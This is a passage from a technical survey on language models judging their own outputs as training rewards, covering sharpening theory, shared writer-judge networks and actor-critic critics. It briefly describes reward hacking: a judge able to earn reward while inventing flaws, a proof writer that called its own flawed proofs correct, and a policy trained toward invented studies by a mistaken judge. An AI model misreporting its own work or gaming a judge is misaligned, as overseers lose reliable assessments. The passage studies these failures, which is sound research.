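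Self-correction requires a more accurate judge than self-judged training does, so these results are weaker evidence against self-judged training than they first appear. Suppose a model gets 955 of 1,000 questions right, about GPT-4's level here, and when judging its own answers it rejects 10% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones. Replacing every rejected answer with a different one would lose about 96 right answers and fix at most 27 wrong ones. But 98% of the accepted answers would be right, so the model's judgments would still be useful for choosing which answers to train on. The results for Llama 2 are harder to explain this way, and they suggest that some models of that time could barely distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones.

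Newer models still have trouble judging their own work. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) measures how much a solver gains when a second model, or the solver itself, checks its solutions. Better solvers were generally also better checkers, but they gained little on any task from checking their own solutions. Models often favored solutions that resembled their own reasoning, and further training in reasoning could strengthen this bias. A checker from a different model family often helped more. This is the most serious objection to the premise, because even a model that is generally a good judge can judge its own work poorly.

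### Carrying the judgment into the policy

Pang and colleagues also trained a policy on self-judgments. A frozen copy of a 780-million-parameter FLAN-T5 graded each answer as correct or incorrect, or on a scale of 1 to 10, and PPO made highly graded answers more likely. Average accuracy on 12 reasoning tasks rose by 5.6%.

Training a policy on its own judgments can improve it, but a weak signal brings only part of the possible gain. A parallel run with the correct answers as the reward shows how much more the policy could have learned. On a task of counting objects in a list, self-judgment raised accuracy from 31.9% to 35.4%, while the correct answers raised it to 42.6%. On a yes-or-no puzzle about who is lying, accuracy rose from 43.6% to 52.9% with self-judgment and to 72.2% with the correct answers. Guessing would give about 50% on that puzzle, so the self-trained model may have learned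 little about it. When Pang and colleagues trained on five tasks and tested on five others, average accuracy rose by only 0.8 points.

*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports a stronger link between the two skills. On six benchmarks, three models trained only to judge their own solutions became about as good at answering as models trained only to answer, and sometimes better. Qwen2.5-1.5B did better on all six. The models trained to judge also produced shorter reasoning, perhaps because they detected sooner when a solution was likely to be wrong. However, training a model to judge correctly normally requires an answer key, so these results are evidence that the skills overlap, but they don't show that a model can improve either one without outside help.

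### The closed-loop objection

Even if all three premises hold, it is reasonable to ask where the improvement comes from. A model that writes, grades and learns from its own replies receives nothing from the world. Information theory has a precise form of this worry, the data-processing inequality. Let $I(A;B)$ measure how much knowing $B$ reveals about $A$. If developers compute new weights only from the old weights and random sampling, then

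$$I(\text{truth};\,\text{new weights}) \le I(\text{truth};\,\text{old weights})$$

The inequality is correct, but it concerns what information the weights contain, not how easily that information can be extracted. The number 8,633 determines its prime factors, 89 and 97, but someone who needs the factors still benefits from being told them. Similarly, a model's weights may determine that one reply is better than another even if the model seldom writes the better one.

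Most practical loops aren't completely closed either, since people write the judging instructions. Huang, Chen and colleagues show how much those instructions can matter. They repeated an earlier experiment in which a model had to include a set of concepts in its text, and self-correction raised its score from 53.0 to 61.1. But the review prompt stated the requirements more fully than the original prompt did. When they put the full requirements in the original prompt, the first attempts scored 81.8, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1. Training a policy to follow a good rubric without seeing it is still useful, but the information comes from whoever wrote the rubric.

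### Sharpening

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, turn the reply to the closed-loop objection into mathematics. They call a training process sharpening if it moves probability toward the replies that the starting model already rates most highly. The rating can be any reward computed from the model itself. For their proofs they chose the simplest, the logarithm of the probability that the starting model gives to the whole reply:

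$$r_{\text{self}}(x,y) = \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)$$

A model may need training to write the reply to which it assigns the highest probability, because it chooses one token at a time. Suppose a reply can begin with "Try", which has a probability of 60%, or "First", which has 40%. Ten equally likely replies begin with "Try", so each has a probability of 6%. Only one reply begins with "First", so it has a probability of 40%. Always choosing the most likely next token produces a 6% reply instead of the 40% one. Computing the probability of a given reply is easy, but finding the most probable reply can take an impractical amount of search.

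Training on this reward with the standard pipeline's penalized objective ideally produces a policy proportional to $\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)^{1+1/\beta}$. If three replies have probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%, then $\beta=1$ raises the first to 47%, and $\beta=0.1$ raises it to 92%. This helps if the first reply is right, but if it is wrong, a small $\beta$ makes the error almost certain.

Their main theorem covers a simpler method, in which the model writes $N$ replies to each prompt and learns to imitate the most probable one. It gives the number of samples $m$ that suffice for the trained model to write the starting model's top reply with probability of at least $1-\delta$, on all but a fraction $\epsilon$ of prompts:

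$$m = O\!\left(\frac{C_{\text{cov}}\,\log(|\Pi|/\rho)\,\log(1/\delta)}{\delta\,\epsilon^2}\right), \qquad C_{\text{cov}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y^*(x)\mid x)}\right]$$

Here $y^*(x)$ is the top reply, $|\Pi|$ is the number of models that training could produce, and $\rho$ is the chance that the guarantee fails. Huang, Block and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no method that only samples replies and looks up their probabilities can do much better.

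The theorem depends on two conditions, and the reinforcement learning version adds a third:

- **Coverage.** The starting model must write its top reply often enough for sampling to find it. If that reply has a probability of 10%, $C_{\text{cov}}$ is 10. If it has 200 tokens, each with a probability of 90%, $C_{\text{cov}}$ is about 1.4 billion. A looser version of the theorem accepts replies that are nearly as probable as the top one and needs much less coverage.
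- **Realizability.** The network must be able to represent the improved distribution.
- **Margin.** The top reply must be more probable than the runner-up by some fixed factor, since otherwise the rewards barely distinguish them. A variant that deliberately explores unusual replies can do without coverage, but only if the set of possible models has a suitable structure.

These conditions determine whether a model can learn to write the reply it rates highest, but only experiments can show whether that reply is any good. Huang, Block and colleagues drew 50 replies per question from seven models on tests with checkable answers and kept the most probable. This beat ordinary random sampling in every case and often beat taking the most likely token at each step. It did worse when the model was weak at the task or gave high probability to short answers that left out the reasoning.

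Training on the selected replies transferred some of the gain to the policy. In relative terms, the accuracy of Phi-3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, rose by 19% on competition mathematics, 12% on logic questions and 2% on school mathematics. These figures come from the best checkpoint in each run, so they are somewhat optimistic.

### Repeated rounds

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* analyzes a single round of training with a fixed reward. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* extends the analysis to many rounds, each using the current policy's log-probability as the reward. In that paper, $\kappa_0$ describes the starting model. It is the same quantity as $C_{\text{cov}}$ and is large when the model is unsure of its top replies. The paper proves that after one round on $n$ samples, the share of prompts on which the model is still unsure can be at least about $\sqrt{\kappa_0\log|\Pi|/n}$. One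 round may therefore fail if the model starts out unsure.

For $T$ rounds, the paper bounds the share of prompts on which the final model $\pi_T$ gives its own top reply $y_T^*$ a probability of $1-\delta$ or less:

$$\Pr\big[\pi_T(y_T^*\mid x)\le 1-\delta\big] \;\lesssim\; \frac{1}{\delta\gamma}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{cn}} + \sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n\,q^{T-1}}}\right), \qquad q = 1+\sqrt{cn}$$

The margin $\gamma$ measures how far the top reply stays ahead of the runner-up, and $c$ is the lowest probability that any model in the sequence gives to its top reply on any prompt. The result again requires realizability. With $n=10{,}000$ and $c=0.01$, each extra round divides the term containing $\kappa_0$ by about 3.3. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* concludes that the starting model's influence fades exponentially and that repeated rounds can overcome a poor start.

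The formula supports this conclusion less well than it seems to. The definition of $c$ includes the starting model, so $\kappa_0$ is at most $1/c$. In the example, the first term in the parentheses is 0.1, and the second starts at no more than 0.1. Removing the second term therefore at most halves the bound. The first term also still depends on the starting model if that model had the lowest confidence in its replies.

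Repeated rounds should also make a model more confident for a simpler reason. With unlimited data, each round raises every reply's probability to a power greater than one and rescales the results, so the most likely reply becomes even more likely. The order of the replies never changes, so the final model's most likely reply is the same as the starting model's. A model that ends up giving the same wrong answer every time therefore counts as a success under the theorem. The paper describes the early rounds as "not aimed at fitting an external true preference".

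The results therefore apply only partly to prompted judging. Huang, Block and colleagues note that a written grade can also serve as the self-reward in the sharpening framework, but they neither tested this nor proved that it works. The need for coverage still broadly applies, because a judge can only reward replies that the policy writes. Coarse grades may make coverage easier, since many replies can get a 5, but they also create ties between good and mediocre replies.

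The larger difference is that a prompted judge can rank replies differently from the policy's probabilities. For the career question, the generic list may well be the most probable reply, in which case log-probability would always rank it first. A judge with a suitable rubric can instead rank the less probable reply higher because it groups its ideas by cause, so prompted judging leaves room for improvement that log-probability does not. For the same reason, the judge can also rank the reply with the invented study higher, and neither theory limits how often that happens.

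*Why Self-Rewarding Works* predicts large early gains followed by a plateau, and cites the experiments of Yuan and colleagues as matching this prediction. In those experiments, however, the rewards were written grades, and the model's win rate rose almost as much in the second round as in the first.

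## One network as both generator and evaluator

The simplest way to have a dialogue model judge its own responses is to give it a different prompt. Developers can also give one network two output layers, one for words and one for scores, or train the same weights on both writing and judging. These designs differ in how much memory and computing time they save, and in how much training on one task affects performance on the other.

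| Design | Extra weights | Cost of a grade | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| One set of weights, two prompts | None | The network reads a judging prompt and writes a verdict | Only writing gets practice, and judging changes as a side effect |
| Shared body, separate scoring head | One output layer | Very low, because the head reuses what the body has computed | Both tasks change the body, and each changes its own head |
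| One set of weights, trained on both tasks | None | As for two prompts, or a few tokens if the verdict is only a rating | Both tasks change all the weights |

A separate judge with 7 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 14 GB of memory. Using the same network to generate and judge replies avoids this extra memory use, but a written justification takes just as long to produce. The shared network can also avoid processing the reply a second time, but only if the grading request comes after the conversation and the reply. If the judging instructions come first, the network has to process the reply again, because a language model's computation for each token depends on all the text before it.

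The gradient of an objective is the direction in which a small change to the weights improves it fastest. Let $g_W$ be the gradient for writing and $g_J$ the gradient for judging. A small step of size $\eta$ along $g_J$ changes the writing objective by about

$$\Delta_W \approx \eta\, g_W^{\top} g_J$$

Judging practice improves writing if the two tasks require similar changes (a positive product) and worsens it if they require opposite changes (a negative product). The formula is symmetric, so a step along $g_W$ changes judging by the same amount, even when only writing is being trained.

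### Two early dialogue models

Google trained LaMDA to both write replies and score them, using nearly the same text format for each task. According to *LaMDA* (2022), a writing example contains a conversation and a reply, and the model learns to predict the reply. A scoring example adds the name of a quality, such as "sensible" or "unsafe", followed by a rating of 0 or 1. The model learns to predict only the rating. Since the rating comes last, scoring a reply the model has just written takes only a few more tokens.

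LaMDA writes several candidate replies and discards those whose safety score falls below a threshold. It ranks the rest by

$$3\,P(\text{sensible}) + P(\text{specific}) + P(\text{interesting})$$

A reply with probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2 scores 3.3. Another with 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6 scores 3.8, so the user gets the second reply, even though it is slightly less likely to make sense.

The researchers also used the scores to select training data. The model scored 2.5 million turns of dialogue from its pretraining data, and they fine-tuned it on the 800,000 that passed. It therefore learned by imitating existing conversations that it had approved, not from rewards for its own replies. It had learned to score from crowdworkers' ratings, with five people rating each reply for quality and three for safety. Quality and safety both improved markedly, but the experiment does not separate the effect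 of better training data from the effect of choosing among candidate replies.

Arora, Shuster and colleagues (2022), in *DIRECTOR*, gave a dialogue model with 400 million parameters a second output layer. The usual language head assigns a probability to every possible next token. The classifier head estimates, for each of those tokens, the probability that the reply would be acceptable with that token in it. The model then chooses its next token from the combined distribution

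$$P(x_t) = \frac{1}{Z}\,P_{\text{LM}}(x_t)\,P_{\text{class}}(x_t)^{\gamma}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one and $\gamma$ sets the influence of the classifier. With $\gamma=1$, an insult with a language probability of 50% and a 10% chance of being acceptable has a weight of 0.05. A neutral word with 20% and 90% has a weight of 0.18, so it becomes the more likely choice.

Training alternates between ordinary text for the language head and labeled text for the classifier head, and both kinds of text change the shared body. Actor-critic systems can also share a body, but their second head predicts future reward. The table shows how the model responded to toxic messages.

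| Model | Replies classified as safe | Seconds per reply |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 60.7% | 0.23 |
| With a separate classifier that ranks finished replies | 74.6% | 0.25 |
| With a separate classifier that checks ten candidates for each token (FUDGE) | 62.8% | 1.99 |
| Shared body, frozen while the classifier head trains | 77.5% | 0.52 |
| Shared body, trained on both tasks | 90.3% | 0.32 |

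The automatic safety grader was trained on the same datasets as the classifier head, which may inflate the results in the last two rows. A human check gave similar results, with 107 of 150 replies rated safe, compared with 54 for the language model alone.

In the frozen version, the classifier head could use only what the language model had already learned, and it was much less effective against toxicity. On a second task, avoiding contradictions, freezing the body hardly mattered (91.4% against 92.1%). Training one network to both generate and classify also made the language head slightly worse at predicting text in some experiments. Arora and colleagues attribute this to the two objectives competing for the same weights, and suggest that the problem might disappear in larger models.

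### Kimi K2

LaMDA and DIRECTOR used their scores to select text or words. *Kimi K2* (2025), a technical report on a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a model whose judgments serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. It calls the judge a "critic", but this judge compares finished replies. The process has five parts:

1. During supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to judge from a mixture of public and in-house preference data.
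2. In reinforcement learning, it writes several replies to each open-ended prompt.
3. It compares the replies in pairs under written rubrics and ranks them.
4. Training makes the higher-ranked replies more probable.
5. The model also attempts tasks with verifiable rewards, such as mathematics and programming, and the results continually update the judge.

The rubrics combine general criteria, such as clarity and a natural conversational tone, with human-written instructions for particular kinds of request. To guard against easy ways of pleasing a judge, two strict rules forbid a reply from opening with a compliment to the user or explaining why it is a good reply. The model may weigh the criteria against its own preferences, except for any mandatory rubrics.

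For the policy update, the model samples $K$ replies to a prompt and minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left(r(x,y_i)-\bar r(x)-\tau\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i\mid x)}\right)^{2}\right]$$

where $\bar r(x)$ is the average reward of the $K$ replies and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that wrote them. A reply's term is zero when the logarithm of its probability has changed by $(r-\bar r)/\tau$. With $\tau=1$, a reply whose reward is 0.5 above average should become about 1.65 times as probable. A larger $\tau$ makes the changes smaller.

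The fifth part, which is the most original, corrects the judge using answers that a program can check. Suppose the model writes two solutions to an equation and a program finds that only one is right. If the judge preferred the wrong one, training can correct that mistake. *Kimi K2* does not give the exact training objective for this correction. It also leaves unclear whether the writer and the judge always share the same weights, since it describes both a model judging its own outputs and a "critic model" that receives separate updates.

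Correcting the judge on equations helps conversation only if the judge also gets better at judging conversation. *Kimi K2* says that it does, but the published results only compare the finished model with its competitors. For example, K2 won 65.4% of comparisons with a version of ChatGPT-4o on Moonshot's own test of Chinese conversation. That result reflects all of K2's training, so it doesn't show how much the self-judge contributed.

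The rubrics penalize phrases such as "this may not be accurate" and favor a single clear answer, which Moonshot acknowledges may make the model sound more certain than it should. Verifiable tasks would do little to correct this, because a program that checks the final answer to an equation does not measure how confidently the solution is worded.

### DeepSeek-V4

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a design in which the policy network is trained with reinforcement learning to judge replies as well as write them. DeepSeek uses rules and tests for tasks that are easy to check. For other tasks, the policy network itself reads a reply, reasons about it under a rubric and grades it, replacing the conventional reward model that outputs a single number. DeepSeek calls this kind of judge a generative reward model.

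The network is therefore trained both to write replies and to judge them. A small set of human annotations presumably determines which judgments are rewarded, though *DeepSeek-V4* does not explain how.

DeepSeek claims "highly robust scoring" and "superior performance" with few human annotations, but gives no figures for the judge's accuracy and no comparison with a separate reward model. The report gives many comparative figures on other matters, such as the larger V4 model needing 27% as much computation per token as its predecessor when the text is a million tokens long. That saving comes mainly from a new attention mechanism and is not evidence about self-judgment.

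The released model also receives this training only indirectly. DeepSeek first trains more than ten specialist models in areas such as mathematics, programming and following instructions. A single student model then writes its own text and learns to match the specialists' probabilities for each next token. The student's rewards in this stage do not come from grading its own text, so it can benefit from self-judgment only through the specialists.

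### A shared network against a separate judge

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *URPO*, ran the comparison that the two large reports lack. They trained one network on three kinds of data. For mathematics and programming, a program checks the answers. For open-ended requests, the model writes eight replies, scores all eight in one response, and uses those scores as the rewards for GRPO. The third kind of data teaches judging. The model scores $N$ existing replies, and its reward is Kendall's $\tau$, which measures how well its scores $s_i$ match a known ranking $g_i$:

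$$\tau_K = \frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\mathrm{sign}\big[(s_i-s_j)(g_i-g_j)\big]$$

Four replies form six pairs. If the scores order five pairs correctly and one incorrectly, the reward is $(5-1)/6$, or 0.67. A tied pair adds nothing, so giving every reply the same score gives a reward of zero.

For the first 100 steps, the model trains only on checkable problems and known rankings, so that it learns to judge before its judgments are used as rewards. The comparison runs used a separate judge network, trained on the same kind of ranking data and then frozen while the policy trained. The table shows scores with the separate judge first, then scores with the shared network.

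| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average of six mathematics tests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.2 → 44.8 | 32.7 → 35.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after supervised fine-tuning | 39.4 → 42.4 | 31.6 → 31.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36.8 → 39.3 | 39.8 → 39.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B with extra training in reasoning | 36.2 → 41.5 | 26.4 → 27.4 |

The shared network followed instructions better in all four cases, by 2.5 to 5.3 points. In mathematics it was clearly ahead in only one. The unmodified Llama model is missing from the table because its training collapsed, which suggests that a network needs some initial competence for this method to work.

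In the shared network, the weights that write replies also learn from the ranking data, whereas the policy with a separate judge never trains on those data. Some or all of the shared network's advantage could therefore come from the additional data. A cleaner test would train both policies on the rankings and vary only the source of the rewards. The AlpacaEval results also have the usual weakness of relying on one language model, in this case GPT-4o, to assess another.

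### Does practice in one role help the other?

Lu and colleagues also tested how well their models judged replies after training on different mixtures of data. They used RewardBench, which consists of pairs of replies where one is known to be better, so guessing would score about 50%.

| Training data | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen2.5-7B) | 65.6 | 46.6 | 65.8 | 50.8 | 57.2 |
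| Checkable problems and open-ended requests | 76.4 | 48.9 | 61.4 | 62.9 | 62.4 |
| Rankings only (the separate judge) | 96.7 | 63.8 | 86.9 | 86.8 | 83.6 |
| Rankings and open-ended requests | 93.2 | 71.7 | 88.7 | 85.3 | 84.7 |
| Rankings and checkable problems | 94.7 | 73.7 | 87.4 | 84.9 | 85.2 |

The researchers conclude from the last row that practice in reasoning makes a better judge, but the scores by category fit that explanation poorly. Compared with the separate judge, the model scored almost ten points higher on hard chat but about two points lower on reasoning. The model trained on open-ended requests and no reasoning problems showed most of the same gain on hard chat. Practice in writing either kind of answer may help judging a little, but the table does not show that reasoning practice in particular does.

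*URPO* presents 44.8 on AlpacaEval and 85.2 on RewardBench as results of one unified model, but its detailed results show that the scores come from two different training mixtures. The model that scored 85.2 on RewardBench was not trained to answer open-ended requests, and it scored only 31.4 on AlpacaEval, ten points lower than before training. Its mathematics average was 35.0, close to the 35.7 of the model trained on the full mixture. Learning to rank conversational replies clearly did not replace practice in writing them, though the mathematics training may have contributed to the drop.

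Practice at judging seems to help writing much more in mathematics than in conversation. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* found that models trained only to judge their solutions also learned to answer, and then trained both skills as separate objectives. Earlier methods had mainly trained writing, with judging as a minor addition. One likely reason mathematics differs is that checking a solution often means working through the problem again, whereas a model can rank four pieces of career advice without practicing how to write any.

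A judge with separate weights can also improve a policy's writing. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026), a policy writes a solution, receives comments from a frozen judge and revises its work. The reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct. Training improved the policy's first attempts even when no judge was present, although the policy could have relied on the comments to fix poor ones.

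### Learning to judge proofs

Proofs in ordinary language are harder to check than equations but easier to check than conversation. They have no final number for a program to check, but an expert can point to a faulty step. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write such proofs and find the errors in them.

Training began with the judge. Mathematicians gave each proof a score $s$: 1 if it was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it had minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it had serious flaws. The judge had to list a proof's problems and then give its own score $s'$, and its reward was $1-|s'-s|$. It could therefore earn the full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score, even if it made up the flaws it listed.

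To close the loophole, mathematicians also rated the judge's analyses, and a second judge learned to predict those ratings. Multiplying the first judge's reward by the second judge's rating raised the average quality of the analyses from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same. The second judge's ratings were used both as part of the reward and to measure the improvement, so some of the gain may only reflect what that judge tends to rate highly.

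The proof writer then started from the judge's weights, while the judge supplied its rewards. When the researchers asked a writer to produce a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate judge easily found flaws. Apparently, starting from a good judge does not make a model honest about its own work. The researchers therefore trained it to assess itself, using the reward

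$$R = 0.76\,R_{\text{proof}} + 0.24\,R_{\text{score}}\,R_{\text{analysis}}$$

for responses in the required format. $R_{\text{proof}}$ is the judge's score for the proof, $R_{\text{score}}$ measures how close the writer's own score comes to it, and $R_{\text{analysis}}$ rates the written self-assessment. Suppose that rating is 1 whenever the writer scores itself correctly. A hopeless proof then earns 0.24 if the writer admits that it fails and nothing if the writer calls it perfect. A proof with a minor gap earns 0.62 with an honest assessment, and a sound proof earns 1. Honesty pays at every level, but writing a better proof always pays more.

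In later rounds, the judge started from a model that combined both skills, so training in each role continued to shape the other. In the hardest tests, the final writer did all the writing and checking. For each problem it wrote 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times and revised the best for up to 16 rounds. Human experts found that it had solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. One network can be very good at both tasks, but Shao and colleagues do not compare it with two separately trained networks, so their results don't show whether sharing a network helps.

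### What trains the judge

Suppose the judging role learns only from its own verdicts and earns a reward for giving the same verdict twice. If the judge accepts a reply with probability $p$, two independent verdicts agree with probability

$$p^2+(1-p)^2$$

This is 0.52 when $p$ is 0.6, and it reaches 1 when the judge always accepts or always rejects. The formula does not depend on the quality of the reply. A judge that gave every reply five points would earn the maximum reward, but GRPO could learn nothing from its grades.

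A reward for telling replies apart rules out that solution, but it can allow a model to exaggerate the gap between its scores without making them more accurate. *RewardVerse* (2026), a method for judging videos, trains a rubric writer and a scorer together. The rubric writer gets a higher reward when the scores separate the videos that people prefer from the others. The scorer could exaggerate the gap if it trained on the same reward, so it has a separate training objective that keeps the gap realistic.

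The *URPO* results show what happens when the judging role gets no outside signal. The model that trained without rankings graded its own replies to open-ended requests, yet scored only 62.4 on RewardBench and did no better than chance on hard chat. Adding rankings raised the mean by more than 20 points. All the systems in this section use some outside signal to train the judge:

| System | What trains the judging role |
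|---|---|
| LaMDA | Crowdworkers' ratings of quality and safety |
| DIRECTOR | Human labels for toxicity and contradiction, automatic labels for repetition |
| Kimi K2 | Preference data at the start, then results on verifiable tasks |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Reinforcement learning with rubrics and a small set of human annotations |
| URPO | Known rankings of replies by people or other models |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | Experts' scores at first, then automatic labels |

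The signals differ in how closely they match the judge's task. LaMDA's crowdworkers rated the same qualities the model had to score. Kimi K2's verifiable tasks keep producing new corrections with little effort, but they can't be used to determine which of two sympathetic replies is kinder, so the judge has to rely on its initial preference data and the rubrics for that.

DeepSeekMath-V2 comes closest to a judge that trains itself. In the last two training rounds, automatic labels replaced human ones entirely. The model analyzed each new proof many times, and further checks tested whether the reported errors were real. A proof received a low score if enough analyses found errors that these checks confirmed, and a score of 1 if no analysis found a valid error. Unclear cases went to experts or were left out. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with expert judgments but give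 no figure.

This differs from rewarding agreement, because one well-supported objection can outweigh many approvals. If each analysis has an independent 10% chance of catching a flaw, the chance that 64 analyses all miss it is about 0.1%. The judge can then learn to find flaws in one reading that previously took it many. But if the model cannot recognize a certain kind of error, every analysis will miss it, and the faulty proof will enter the training data labeled as perfect.

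The same procedure might catch the invented study in the career advice, provided the model sometimes flags the study as possibly invented and can then confirm that it is. It would be much less useful for judging whether the advice suits the person who asked, because unsuitable advice may contain no error that further checks could confirm.

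## Self-judgment and the critic in actor-critic learning

Moonshot calls the judge in Kimi K2 a "critic", and Fan and colleagues use the same word for the judge in AudioRSI. Since the 1980s, reinforcement learning researchers have also used the word for something else, a learned estimate of the policy's expected reward. This kind of critic and a self-judge both assign a number to the policy's output, but their mistakes have very different consequences.

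### Actors, critics and values

In an actor-critic method, the actor is the policy, which chooses an action $a_t$ in each state $s_t$. For a dialogue model, the state is the text so far, and the action is the next token or the next whole reply. The value of a state is the total reward that the policy can expect from there on:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{k\ge 0}\gamma^k r_{t+k}\;\middle|\; s_t=s\right]$$

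The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the same expectation on the condition that the policy takes action $a$ now. Subtracting the value gives the advantage:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

An action with a positive advantage is better than what the policy does on average in that state.

Nobody knows the true values, so the critic, usually a neural network, learns an estimate $V(s)$. It learns from the temporal-difference error, the gap between what it expected and what it expects one step later:

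$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Suppose the critic estimates that a conversation will earn a reward of 0.5. The model then asks a good question, which earns no immediate reward but raises the critic's estimate to 0.7. With $\gamma=1$, the temporal-difference error is +0.2. Training uses this error to raise the critic's estimate for the earlier state and to make the question more probable. If the critic's estimates are exact, the average temporal-difference error after an action equals that action's advantage.

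Barto, Sutton and Anderson used this arrangement in 1983 to balance a pole on a simulated cart. The only outside signal was a penalty when the pole fell or the cart reached the end of its track, often long after the push that caused the failure. Their critic learned to predict the penalty, which gave the actor a signal at every step.

The mathematical guarantees came later, in 2000. *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning With Function Approximation*, by Sutton, McAllester and colleagues, showed how an approximate action-value or advantage function can help estimate the gradient of expected reward, and proved that a version of the method converges to a locally optimal policy. Konda and Tsitsiklis proved convergence for methods in which the critic learns faster than the actor, so that the critic's estimates keep up with the changing policy.

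### Where the reward comes from

In actor-critic learning, the critic predicts a reward that comes from elsewhere, and each reward corrects its predictions. When a language model judges its own responses, its judgments are the reward, and nothing in training corrects them unless developers add an outside signal, such as the results on verifiable tasks used for Kimi K2.

A policy with only two replies is enough to prove that this matters. Let the policy answer the career question either with the list sorted by cause, whose true reward is $r_1=1$, or with the invented study, whose true reward is $r_2=0$. It chooses the list with probability $p=\sigma(\theta)$, where $\theta$ is its only weight. The average reward is $pr_1+(1-p)r_2$, and its gradient is

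$$p(1-p)(r_1-r_2)$$

If the policy chooses each reply half the time, this is 0.25. The positive sign means that training makes the list more probable.

In practice, the algorithm estimates the gradient from sampled replies. It subtracts the critic's estimate $b$, known as a baseline, from the reward and multiplies the result by the gradient of the reply's log-probability. That gradient is $1-p$ for the list and $-p$ for the invented study, so the average update is

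$$p(1-p)(r_1-b) - (1-p)p(r_2-b) = p(1-p)(r_1-r_2)$$

The baseline cancels whatever its value. The table shows the update to $\theta$ after each reply, with good and bad critics and with a correct and a mistaken judge.

| Rewards for the list and the invented study | Critic's baseline | Update after the list | Update after the invented study | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 (correct) | 0.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
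| 1 and 0 (correct) | 5 | −2 | +2.5 | +0.25 |
| 0.4 and 0.9 (mistaken) | 0.65 | −0.125 | −0.125 | −0.125 |
| 0.4 and 0.9 (mistaken) | 5 | −2.3 | +2.05 | −0.125 |

If the critic predicts a reward of 5 when the average is 0.5, the updates still average to the gradient, +0.25, but they are noisy. Their standard deviation is 2.25, so it takes 81 samples to bring the random error in their average down to the size of the gradient. The critic is unlikely to stay that far off for long, since every reward is 0 or 1 and pulls its estimate down.

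The mistaken judge reverses the gradient, and the policy learns to invent studies. Neither more samples nor a better critic helps. If the critic estimates the judge's average score perfectly, the noise disappears and every update goes in the wrong direction. By the end of training, the judge's average score has risen from 0.65 to almost 0.9, while the true average reward has fallen from 0.5 to almost 0.

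Only the difference between the judge's two scores matters here, so a judge that is equally lenient with both does no harm. The baseline cancels exactly for this simple gradient and approximately for PPO, which clips some updates.

### Critics that stand in for the reward

The proof assumes that the critic's estimate does not depend on the reply chosen and that the update still uses the real reward. Many actor-critic methods break one of these assumptions, and the critic's errors then bias the gradient.

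One way to break them is bootstrapping, which uses the critic's estimate of the next state's value in place of the rewards that follow. Suppose neither career reply earns an immediate reward. The conversations they lead to eventually earn 1 and 0, but the critic predicts 0.4 and 0.9. An algorithm that updates the policy before the conversations end then uses 0.4 and 0.9 as rewards, and the average update is −0.125, the same as with the mistaken judge. A critic that estimates an action value for each reply causes the same bias if its estimates replace the rewards.

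The critic's error shrinks, however, because each conversation ends with a reward that corrects the critic's estimate. If each final reward closes 10% of the gap between the estimate and the outcome, the critic ranks the two replies correctly after four updates on each. This assumes that the policy still tries both replies, which a strong early bias could prevent. A frozen self-judge that scores the replies 0.4 and 0.9 will still give those scores after a million conversations.

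PPO usually mixes real rewards with the critic's estimates. It adds up temporal-difference errors with decreasing weights:

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l\ge 0}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}$$

With $\lambda=1$, the intermediate value estimates cancel, leaving the actual discounted rewards minus $V(s_t)$, so the critic is only a baseline. With $\lambda=0$, the sum contains one real reward, and the rest comes from the critic's estimates. Raising $\lambda$ reduces bias but adds noise.

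*Phasic Policy Gradient* (Cobbe, Hilton et al., 2020) used $\lambda=0.95$ and $\gamma=0.999$ for video games. If a dialogue model used the same settings with a single reward at the end of a reply, that reward would have a weight of about 0.00003 in the advantage of a token 200 tokens earlier. The critic's value estimates would then provide almost all of the training signal for the opening words of a long reply.

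| | Critic | Self-judge |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The text so far, often an unfinished reply | The conversation, one or more finished replies, and judging instructions |
| Output | The reward to expect from this point on | A grade or a choice, often with written reasons |
| Training target | Rewards that the policy actually receives | None in the basic loop |
| Time of use | During training, at every token or turn | During training, after the reply is complete |
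| Effect of an error | Noise, or a bias that later rewards can reduce | Training toward the wrong replies |

A deployed model needs neither the judge nor the critic to answer a user, so both can use information that the policy will never have. For example, *Dialogue Evaluation with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a critic that receives the user's goal directly, while the policy has to infer it from the conversation. To guard against overrating unfamiliar replies, the critic also computes several estimates for each reply, with random parts of its network switched off, and keeps the lowest.

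### A reward and a critic in the same training run

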